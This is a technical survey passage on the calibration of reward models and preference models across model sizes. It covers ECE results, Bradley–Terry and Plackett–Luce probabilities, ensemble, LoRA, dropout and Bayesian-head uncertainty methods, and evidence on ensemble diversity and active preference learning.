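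Gleave and Irving plotted reliability diagrams in which the points were generally close to the diagonal, and closer for larger models and for models trained on more comparisons. They published these results as curves without ECE values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The accuracy figures suggest that size could have a modest effect on calibration. On the Reddit test set, accuracy was 60.7% at 117M parameters, 61.8% at 417M and 64.8% at 1.3B. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if the smallest and largest models had the same average confidence, the smallest would be only about 4 percentage points more overconfident.

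Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven preference models (their name for reward models) across a much wider range of sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To check calibration, they plotted accuracy against the margin and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

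"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" does not compare calibration across model sizes, but it does report that small models were less robust to training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Raising the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the loss from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13M model and by 1.5% for the 52B model. The mixture may therefore have harmed calibration more at small sizes too, although error rates alone can't show this.

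Bai and colleagues also found that calibration was worse for responses with high scores. Good responses are harder to tell apart. One of their preference models ranked 74% of pairs correctly when an early assistant wrote the responses, but only 67% when policies already trained with RLHF wrote them. To compare model sizes fairly, researchers therefore have to test every model on the same responses.

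### RewardUQ: low error from 0.6B to 32B

*RewardUQ* trained reward models starting from Qwen3 backbones of 0.6B to 32B parameters and from Skywork's Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B to 8B. It used four methods that add an uncertainty estimate to each reward, but ran two of them only up to 4B because of the compute they required. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), an older Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). Each model was trained for one pass over the data and then evaluated on RewardBench.

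Expected calibration error (ECE) mostly stayed below 0.10 at all sizes, so even a 0.6B backbone can produce reasonably well-calibrated probabilities. There could still be a trend with size below 0.10, since one model could have an ECE of 0.02 and another 0.09.

The team looked more closely at Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. The 0.6B model's predictions cluster near one half, which is appropriate for a less accurate model. Its predictions further from one half are slightly overconfident.

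An average such as ECE can hide this second problem. Suppose a small reward model has a confidence of 0.60 on 900 pairs and ranks 61% of them correctly. On another 100 pairs its confidence is 0.90, but it ranks only 80% correctly. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.019, which looks good. But a developer who accepts the model's labels only when its confidence is above 0.85 would get 20 wrong labels out of 100, twice as many as expected.

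#### Two meanings of overconfidence

*RewardUQ* also reports that its combined score for accuracy and uncertainty improves less and less as models grow, and attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models. The combined score uses a different definition of confidence from the result for the 0.6B model, so the two findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

For this score, each response has an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap, regardless of the predicted probability. Suppose the rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, and each interval extends 0.1 in both directions. The intervals don't overlap, so the prediction counts as confident, even though a margin of 0.4 gives a probability of only 0.60. If the model ranks 60% of such pairs correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on them, but the other 40% count as confident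 errors.

The penalty for confident errors can also grow even as they become rarer. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors on 100 pairs, 6 of them confident, and a large model makes 10 errors, 5 of them confident. The large model makes fewer confident errors, but they are half of its errors instead of a fifth. The combined score calculates the penalty by dividing the number of confident errors by the sum of all errors and a fifth of the correct rankings, which gives 6/44, or 0.14, for the small model and 5/28, or 0.18, for the large one.

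As in this example, confident errors in the published results generally became less common as size increased, but they fell more slowly than confident correct rankings rose. The claim about larger models can therefore be true even if ECE is low at every size, and a developer who needs only preference probabilities can mostly ignore that claim.

#### How the choice of settings may hide a trend

For each method and backbone, the team searched over learning rates and other settings, using about 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs for validation. It excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 and chose the one with the best combined score from the rest.

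This filter could hide any relationship between size and calibration. If one learning rate gave an ECE of 0.12 at 0.6B and 0.04 at 8B, the search would reject that rate for the small model and find another that keeps its ECE below 0.05. The final models would then look equally well calibrated, although the small one was harder to train well. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can mostly get good calibration at each size by tuning, but not how calibration changes with size when everything else stays the same.

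The filter can't explain the whole result. The team lists only one choice of settings for each method and backbone, so it presumably reused the UltraFeedback settings on the other two training sets. The filter wasn't applied to those sets, but models trained on them also mostly had an ECE below 0.10 on RewardBench.

The team used the Skywork models as starting points for its own reward models, so its results also don't show whether the rewards from Skywork's original heads are calibrated.

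### Calibration on RewardBench 2

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of published reward models using their original rewards. They used the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, except two trained with a different loss, whose outputs don't convert into probabilities in the same way.

Most RewardBench 2 prompts have four responses, so a single margin is not enough. The researchers used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The probability that response i is the best of four is

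P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

For example, a softmax converts rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 to probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. The paper's appendix prints this formula without the exponentials, but a footnote elsewhere explains that models often output the logarithms of the quantities in the formula. Bradley–Terry rewards are logarithms of this kind.

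Each prompt contributes four predictions, one for each response, with a label of 1 for the correct response and 0 for the others. The researchers pooled these predictions and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins. They excluded the Ties category, which left 1,763 prompts and 7,052 predictions.

An ECE pooled over four responses is not comparable with one computed from pairs. Suppose a model always gives its top-ranked response a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the top-ranked response is correct 80% of the time. The model is overconfident about that response by 17 points. The other three are each correct 6.7% of the time on average, so the model is underconfident about them by 5.7 points. Pooling gives an ECE of 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.057, or about 0.085, which is half the error for the top-ranked response.

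Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models also tend to be more accurate, with a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instruction following. They suggest this is because responses in Focus and Safety can be partly right, so a model's confidence can follow their quality, whereas one small mistake can make a math solution entirely wrong.

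They did not analyze the results by size, and the correlation between calibration and accuracy doesn't show how calibration changes with size. For example, if size had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with good calibration, the correlation between size and good calibration could still be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. The leaderboard models also differ in backbone and training data, so even a clear correlation between size and calibration could have another cause.

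### When models state their confidence in words

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven chat models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5B to 14B parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the version used always listed the correct answer first.

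The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Otherwise, this sum is an upper limit on its average confidence.

| Size | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | Sum | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.83 | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.84 |
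| 3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.98 | 0.590 | 0.389 | 0.98 |
| 7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.92 | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.785 | 0.129 | 0.91 |

From 0.5B to 14B parameters, accuracy on ARC rises by 58 points, while the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which approximates mean confidence when a model is overconfident, rises by only 11. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy catches up with nearly constant confidence. The small rise in ECE on ARC between 1.5B and 3B fits this account, since the sum rises by 10 points there and accuracy by 8.5.

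Task difficulty affects calibration as much as model size does. The 7B model has an ECE of 0.211 on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the 1.5B model's 0.210 on ARC. The best temperature for the 7B model is 0.97 on ARC, which means almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. For models below 2B, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, as expected by chance. Even for the best model, this happened only about 66% of the time. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% certainty. He found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task, all with Qwen2.5 at 7B or 14B.

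A developer who uses a small chat model as a judge should therefore check its stated confidence on labelled pairs before treating it as a preference probability.

### Process reward models: the size of the policy also matters

Park and colleagues tested three process reward models, all with 7B parameters, so their results can't show how calibration changes with the reward model's size. They did vary the size of the policy that wrote the solutions, which matters because the chance that a partial solution succeeds depends on which policy continues it.

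The table gives the ECE of one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before any correction, and the share of problems that each policy solves in a single attempt. The two R1 models were trained on long written reasoning from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Policy | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE | AIME solved | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
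| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

On MATH500, the pattern resembles Shen's. The reward model tends to overestimate, and its error is generally smaller for policies that succeed more often. Replacing the 1B Llama policy with the 8B one lowers the ECE by 0.04 with the same reward model.

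On the harder AIME problems, the pattern reverses. The R1-Qwen policy solves the most problems, but the reward model's calibration error is largest on its solutions. Nearly all of that error is overestimation, so adding the ECE to the success rate gives the reward model's rough average score, about 0.65 for R1-Qwen and 0.24 for the 1B Llama. R1-Qwen's solutions scored about 40 points higher, but its success rate was only 14 points higher. This is plausibly because its reasoning looks competent even when it leads to a wrong answer.

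A developer who keeps the same process reward model but changes the policy should therefore measure calibration again.

### Does the same mechanism apply to margins?

Stated confidence stays high in small models because nothing in Shen's experiment adjusts it to their accuracy. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, adjusts a reward model's margins during training.

To see how, suppose we multiply all of a model's margins by a number s and choose the s that gives the lowest loss on the training pairs. If training has already found the best scale, s is 1, and the slope of the loss at that point is zero. Writing |m| for the size of a pair's margin, this condition becomes

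Σ |m| · (correct − confidence) = 0

where "correct" is 1 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. In other words, average confidence must equal accuracy on the training pairs when larger margins get more weight.

If all the margins have the same size, the condition is that confidence equals accuracy. A small model that ranks 70% of the training pairs correctly would then have margins of log(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. A larger one that ranks 85% correctly would have margins of 1.73. So the less accurate model is less confident, which fits the clustering near one half in RewardUQ's 0.6B model. Shen's mechanism therefore shouldn't apply to new pairs that resemble the training data, provided the model ranks them about as accurately.

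#### Memorized training pairs

That condition fails if the model memorizes its training data. Suppose a model ranks 95% of the training pairs correctly after several passes, but only 80% of new ones. If its margins were all the same size, its confidence would settle at 0.95, which is 15 points too high for new pairs. Larger backbones can memorize more easily, which would worsen their calibration, but more data makes memorizing harder.

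This may explain part of the benefit that Gleave and Irving found from more data. Their larger models were better calibrated even though at least some of their experiments used several passes over the data, so any extra memorization in those models was evidently too weak to reverse the trend between 117M and 1.3B parameters. RewardUQ's models and most of Bai and colleagues' preference models were trained for only one pass, which limits memorization at every size.

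#### Unfamiliar prompts

Shen's mechanism can recur when the test prompts differ from the training data. Training sets the scale of the margins, and nothing adjusts it afterwards. If accuracy falls on new prompts while the margins stay large, the model becomes overconfident.

Unfamiliar prompts could harm the calibration of small models most, because their accuracy can fall further. Nikulkov's 0.6B reward model ranked most held-out pairs correctly but did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, while the 32B model did well on both. If margins were as large on RewardBench 2 as on the held-out pairs, the 0.6B model would be badly overconfident there and the 32B model much less so. But margins might also shrink on unfamiliar prompts, and accuracy figures can't show whether they do.

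Temperature scaling can't fully calibrate a model that ranks most pairs in a category wrongly. Shen proves that if every confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, no temperature can bring the ECE below one half minus the accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 0.5B still had an ECE of 0.283 on TruthfulQA after temperature scaling, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.276.

The same limit applies to preference pairs if we list the higher-scoring response first, because the confidence is then at least one half at any temperature. The earlier 27B Skywork model ranked 42.1% of RM-Bench's Hard comparisons correctly, so even the best temperature would leave an ECE of about 0.08 on them. Platt scaling fixed this for Shen's models by lowering confidence below one half, but for a reward model that would mean reversing the ranking.

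#### A more direct test

Skywork's released reward models would allow a cleaner test of size, because the four Qwen3 models share training data. A developer could score one set of labelled pairs with all four, using their original heads, and fit a temperature to each. A temperature that falls towards 1 as size increases would mean the smaller models are more overconfident. Repeating the test on an unfamiliar kind of prompt would show whether the difference grows there.

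The test would need more pairs than an ordinary calibration check. With 1,000 pairs like those in the earlier worked example, each temperature has a standard error of about 0.12, so the difference between two independently measured temperatures has a standard error of about 0.17. That is too large to detect a change from 1.4 to 1.2. With 8,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.06. Using the same pairs for every model would probably reduce it further, since the models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

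## Adding an uncertainty estimate to a small reward model

A developer needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty to find the prompts on which a reward model has too little knowledge, because good average calibration doesn't identify them. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to produce this estimate. Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, then combines them into an interval from r − c·u to r + c·u, where c is a fixed multiplier. A wide interval means that very different rewards would fit the training data about equally well.

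### Four methods

#### An ensemble of small heads

The simplest method freezes the backbone and trains several heads on its final-token embedding. *RewardUQ* uses K = 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. The reward is the average over the heads, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

r = (1/K) Σ r_k, u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) )

The heads start from different random weights. An optional penalty keeps each one near its starting point, so that they don't all converge on the same function.

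On a 0.6B backbone with an embedding width of 1,024, the 20 heads have about 3 million parameters, half a percent of the model. The backbone processes each response only once. The heads also add little storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten linear heads on Google's Gemma 2B. Those heads have 20,480 parameters in total, and the whole ensemble takes up 9.3 gigabytes on disk, while ten separate reward models would need about 93.

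#### An ensemble of low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a backbone's weight matrices unchanged and adds a trainable correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so at rank 16 the correction to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 32,768 parameters instead of about a million. *RewardUQ* trains eight such adapters, each with its own linear head, and computes r and u as before.

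The adapters can differ at every layer, so their scores can vary more than those of heads on a frozen embedding. But each adapter changes the computation throughout the network, so the backbone has to process each response eight times, once per adapter. Scoring with eight adapters on a 0.6B backbone takes about as much arithmetic as scoring with one 4.8B model.

#### Dropout on an implied reward

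Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward, which follows from rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

A response has a high reward if training made it more likely. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses.

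*RewardUQ* estimates uncertainty with dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of the embedding to zero just before the policy's output layer. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but *RewardUQ* leaves it on and computes the reward 20 times, each time with a new random choice of entries. The mean of the 20 rewards is r, and their standard deviation is u.

This method trains the whole policy once, but scoring also requires the original policy, π_ref. The output layer runs 20 times for each response token, which takes a lot of computation for a small model with a large vocabulary. In the 0.8B Qwen3.5 model, that layer has about 254 million weights, so 20 runs take about six times as much arithmetic as one pass through the entire model.

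#### A Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian method freezes the backbone and trains one linear head, r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ the head's weights. It treats the weights as uncertain. Before training, they have a normal distribution centred on zero. After training, the method approximates their distribution by a normal one around the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹. The uncertainty of a reward is then

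u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the starting distribution. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the pair.

For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates. In 100 training pairs the responses differ by 1 in the first coordinate, and in 4 pairs they differ by 1 in the second. If we set w to 1 and ignore λ, H has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A response with z = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) has a larger uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5, because fewer training pairs differ in the second coordinate.

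*RewardUQ* sets w to 1 because the exact weights change whenever the head does, so using them would mean recomputing the whole sum each time labels arrive. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, this shortcut makes u at most half as large as it should be wherever the data outweighs the starting distribution. It also uses a multiplier c of 0.5 here, compared with 2 for the 20 heads and for dropout. The resulting intervals can help a developer compare responses, but the developer shouldn't read them as 95% ranges.

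This method takes the least compute of the four. It requires one pass through the backbone, plus about a million multiplications per response to compute u at a width of 1,024, which is far fewer than a 0.6B backbone needs for a single token.

### Why ensemble rewards must be centred

The free constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect a single model's comparisons, but it can ruin an ensemble's uncertainty estimate. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 101.5 and 100.5. The margin is 1 for both heads, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the heads is about 71.

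The solution used by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, is to add a small penalty to the loss:

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The penalty is lowest when the two rewards in a pair add up to zero. In the example, it would move both heads towards 0.5 and −0.5, removing the false disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01. *RewardUQ* includes the same penalty for its heads and adapters and describes the step as crucial. However, its search for settings chose a strength of zero for the head ensemble on three of ten backbones. On all three, the search chose to use the penalty that keeps heads near their starting weights, which may also have limited the drift.

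The Bayesian head has a related problem in that both responses can have a large u even when the margin between them is well determined. Its matrix H is built only from differences between responses, so any part of the embedding that depends on the prompt alone cancels out, and training provides almost no information in that direction. Computing the uncertainty of the margin directly, as √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)), avoids this.

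### From intervals to a range of probabilities

Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across heads, and response B has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With c = 2, the interval for A runs from 0.6 to 1.8 and the interval for B from 0.0 to 0.8, so they overlap between 0.6 and 0.8.

The mean margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The lowest plausible reward for A and the highest for B give a lower bound of σ(0.6 − 0.8) = 0.45. The highest for A and the lowest for B give an upper bound of σ(1.8 − 0.0) = 0.86. This range includes 0.5, so the intervals don't determine which response is better.

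These bounds can be much too wide because they don't account for which head produced which reward. The following three heads have the same means and deviations as the example.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Margin | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All three heads score A higher than B by a similar amount. Head 1 scores both responses low and head 3 scores both high, so most of the variation between heads cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's. Two standard deviations either side of the mean margin gives a range from 0.6 to 1.0, which corresponds to a probability between 0.65 and 0.73 that A is preferred.

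In general, the deviation of the margin is √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B), where s_A and s_B are the deviations of the two rewards and ρ is their correlation across heads. In this example, it is 0.1 when ρ = 1, 0.36 when ρ = 0, and 0.5 when ρ = −1. Only the last value reproduces the bounds of 0.45 and 0.86. The interval method therefore always assumes the worst case, in which every head that scores A too high scores B too low. The deviation of the margin is a better choice for a developer who only compares pairs.

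### Measuring whether the intervals are any good

*RewardUQ* counts a model's ranking of a pair as confident when the two intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. If a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and ranks the other 10 wrongly, 2 of them confidently, its rates are 60% and 2%. About 3% of its confident rankings are wrong (2 of 62), compared with 10% of all its rankings, so in this example a ranking is more likely to be correct when the intervals don't overlap.

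The ranking score combines these counts:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong rankings, and CT and CF count the confident ones in each group. The example scores 60/92 − 2/28 = 0.58. The factor of 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. At 0, the score would depend only on the shares of correct and wrong rankings that are confident. At 1, it would be the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate.

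This score can favor a model that has no uncertainty estimate. If every interval in the example had zero width, all 100 predictions would count as confident, and the score would rise to 90/92 − 10/28 = 0.62. The team acknowledges that with a factor of 1 such a model's score depends only on its accuracy, but a factor of 0.2 doesn't remove the problem. A fair way to read any ranking score is to compare it with the score the same model would get with zero-width intervals.

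The bound calibration error tests whether the probability bounds hold on average. It groups predictions by their lower bound and penalizes a group only if annotators chose the response less often than the group's average lower bound. If 200 of 1,000 predictions have an average lower bound of 0.70 but annotators chose the response only 64% of the time, the group adds 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 to the error. If they chose it 80% of the time, the group adds nothing. Using upper bounds instead gives the same total when the test includes every pair in both orders.

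A model can pass this test too without a useful uncertainty estimate. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair have no error. Zero-width bounds have an error of exactly half the model's ordinary ECE, because half of the total gap comes from probabilities that are too high. A model with an ECE of 0.02 and zero-width bounds would therefore have a bound error of 0.01, the limit the team set when choosing its settings.

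### Results by size and starting point

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of 20 heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more than the method. On ordinary Qwen3 backbones, the two methods that freeze the backbone scored lower than adapters and dropout. These two frozen-backbone methods improved greatly when they used Skywork's Qwen3 reward models instead. A frozen backbone trained only as a language model may not represent the difference between a good and a bad answer in a form that a small head can use. Adapters and dropout depend less on the starting model because their training changes the backbone.

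The comparison also reflects the amount of preference data, since the Skywork backbones had already been trained on 26 million pairs, about 100 to 400 times as many as in the team's own training sets. The conclusion is the same for developers, who can download those backbones for free. For a small model, the best-supported method is to freeze a released reward model and add a Bayesian head or an ensemble of heads.

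Ranking scores improved by less and less as the backbones grew. The bound calibration error usually stayed below 0.04, and below 0.01 for the 0.6B and 4B backbones that the team examined in detail. The clear exception was the 20-head ensemble on the ordinary 32B Qwen3 backbone, whose bound error rose sharply, and the team suggests that overfitting was the cause. The team tested only frozen, ordinary backbones at 32B, so the failure may be specific to one method and starting point.

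All of these results come from RewardBench, where style alone can identify many of the better responses. The experiments also don't directly measure whether u is larger on the pairs where the model's probability is furthest from the truth.

### The main objection: members from one backbone err alike

Disagreement within an ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't share. Suppose each of 20 members has a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.75. The members' scores will then typically differ from their average by about √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, but the average itself will still have a typical error of about 0.87. A developer who used the disagreement to estimate the ensemble's error would think the ensemble much more accurate than it is.

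Adding members to an ensemble barely helps when their errors are highly correlated. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a study of combining several models when generating text, gives a formula in which m members whose errors have correlation η are equivalent to m / (1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.75, 20 members are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 1.33.

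Here, all the heads misjudge the same response in the same direction, and the error can't be detected from their scores. This differs from the shared error in the three-head example, where each head's error was common to both responses and so canceled in the margin.

#### A test with known probabilities

Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement predicts error. This is difficult with human labels because nobody knows the true probability that annotators would prefer a given summary. So they trained one reward model on all their human comparisons and used it as an oracle. They sampled new labels from the oracle's probabilities, so they knew the true probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these labels.

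The ensemble members shared one pretrained model and differed in their random final layers. The researchers usually gave each member a different random half of the data as well. For every test pair, they compared the variance of the members' probabilities with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. The latter was the best result in the study, but it accounts for only 13% of the variance. Larger backbones improved the correlation modestly, and giving members different data made no significant difference.

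#### Choosing which pairs to label

Gleave and Irving also tested active learning, in which the model helps select the pairs that annotators label. If an uncertainty estimate is good, labels for the most uncertain pairs should be especially informative. They used a 417M reward model to select 4,096 comparisons, each from 16 random candidates. The three selection rules they tested were to choose the pair with a predicted probability closest to one half, to choose the pair with the most disagreement among ensemble members, and to follow the preferences of a randomly selected member.

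None of these rules significantly beat random choice. A likely reason the first failed is that probabilities near one half often reflect divided annotators, whose labels contain little information. Choosing pairs by disagreement should avoid that problem, so its failure suggests that the uncertainty estimates were poor. The weak correlations in the oracle test support this explanation. However, the study covered only summaries, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs. If most of those pairs were about equally informative, even a perfect uncertainty estimate would have helped little.

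Later experiments are somewhat more favorable. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone to choose two of 30 responses for each prompt. A language model labelled the chosen pairs, and the team trained a new 8B reward model on them. Training on random pairs raised the model's RewardBench 2 score by 27.8 points, and training on the most uncertain pairs raised it by 29.7. The team treats differences below 2 points as noise, so the 1.9-point difference is again no clear gain.

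A rule that chose the pair with the highest upper bound on the preference probability did better, gaining 33.9 points. This rule favors a large gap in quality as well as uncertainty. Much of the improvement probably comes from the gap, because a method with no uncertainty estimate gained 31.8 points by having the labelling model score every response and pairing the best with the worst. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new rule based on uncertainty consistently improved reward-model accuracy, so the negative result from 2022 doesn't apply to every selection rule.

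#### Does different pretraining help?

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause, and proposed pretraining several smaller models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B parameters). Within each size, they changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds.

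The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but they often gave the highest score to different responses from the same set of 16. The table shows how often two of them picked the same response.

| Size | Summaries: same pretraining | Summaries: different pretraining | Helpfulness: same pretraining | Helpfulness: different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
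| 770M | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

At every size, reward models with the same pretraining agree more often than those with different pretraining, as Gleave and Irving suspected. The gap is largest for the smaller models, at 25 percentage points on summaries and 21 on helpfulness for 220M models, compared with 17 and 11 for 3B models. So fine-tuning one small backbone several times seems to be an especially poor way to get a diverse ensemble.

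*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found a similar effect outside reward modeling. The researchers pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuned all of them on one task. Generalization to new kinds of input varied widely between pretraining runs, even among models that did equally well on familiar inputs. When they fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

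Reward models that were pretrained differently can still share some errors. In one experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, a policy trained against an ensemble of five reward models, each pretrained differently, began to write about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Policies trained against three of the five members individually also began to overuse lists, so averaging the members couldn't correct the error.

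#### How much diversity a late split loses

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the cost of shared training more precisely. They studied next-word prediction instead of rewards, and defined an ensemble's spread as the amount by which combining the members' predictions lowers their average loss. When members share the first part of their training and then continue separately, the fraction of the spread they lose is about

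0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing half of the training removes 63% of the spread, and sharing 90% removes 82%. Low-rank adapters trained from a late checkpoint had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same point. Reward models built on one released backbone share all of its pretraining, so their loss of spread is at the high end of this range, although fine-tuning on preferences could change the exact numbers.

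Their results also suggest that disagreement between models captures a smaller share of the total error when the models are small. For pairs of Qwen models, making each model 13 times larger would reduce their disagreement by about a quarter but halve the error that remains after combining them. The second figure depends on how predictable text is in principle, which the researchers could only estimate.

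When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between ensemble members, the spread increased, but each member became less accurate, which canceled most of the benefit.

### One 8B model or thirteen 0.6B models?

An 8B backbone has about as many parameters as thirteen 0.6B backbones, so scoring a response with either takes roughly the same arithmetic and memory. The single model is more accurate, while the thirteen provide an average score and a measure of how much they disagree. There appears to be no published test at these sizes, but experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues allow a close comparison at smaller sizes.

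They drew 64 responses to each summary prompt and 32 to each helpfulness prompt from a policy, and chose the one with the highest reward for each prompt. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to an ordinary one from the same policy.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 220M, different pretraining | 1.1B | 72.1% | 75.2% |
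| One 770M | 0.77B | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five 770M, same pretraining | 3.85B | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five 770M, different pretraining | 3.85B | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One 3B | 3B | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The five 220M models do worse than the single 770M model on both tasks, despite having 43% more parameters in total. The five 770M models with different pretraining have 28% more parameters in total than the 3B model, and are about level with it on summaries and slightly better on helpfulness. Five 770M models with the same pretraining are worse than the 3B model on both tasks. This last setup is the closest to what most developers could build, because each size of Qwen3 has only one released pretraining run.

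Other evidence also suggests that very small models make poor ensemble members. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that combining reward models helped more at 160M than at 70M. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a fourth member improved results noticeably but adding a fifth hardly helped, so thirteen members would probably be more than is useful.

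Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a single ordinary language model usually had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters, though its advantage shrank as size increased. The main exception is when training data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of three 300M models trained on limited text had a lower loss than the best projected for a single model of any size. Those three models were pretrained separately, so the result doesn't apply to thirteen copies of one backbone.

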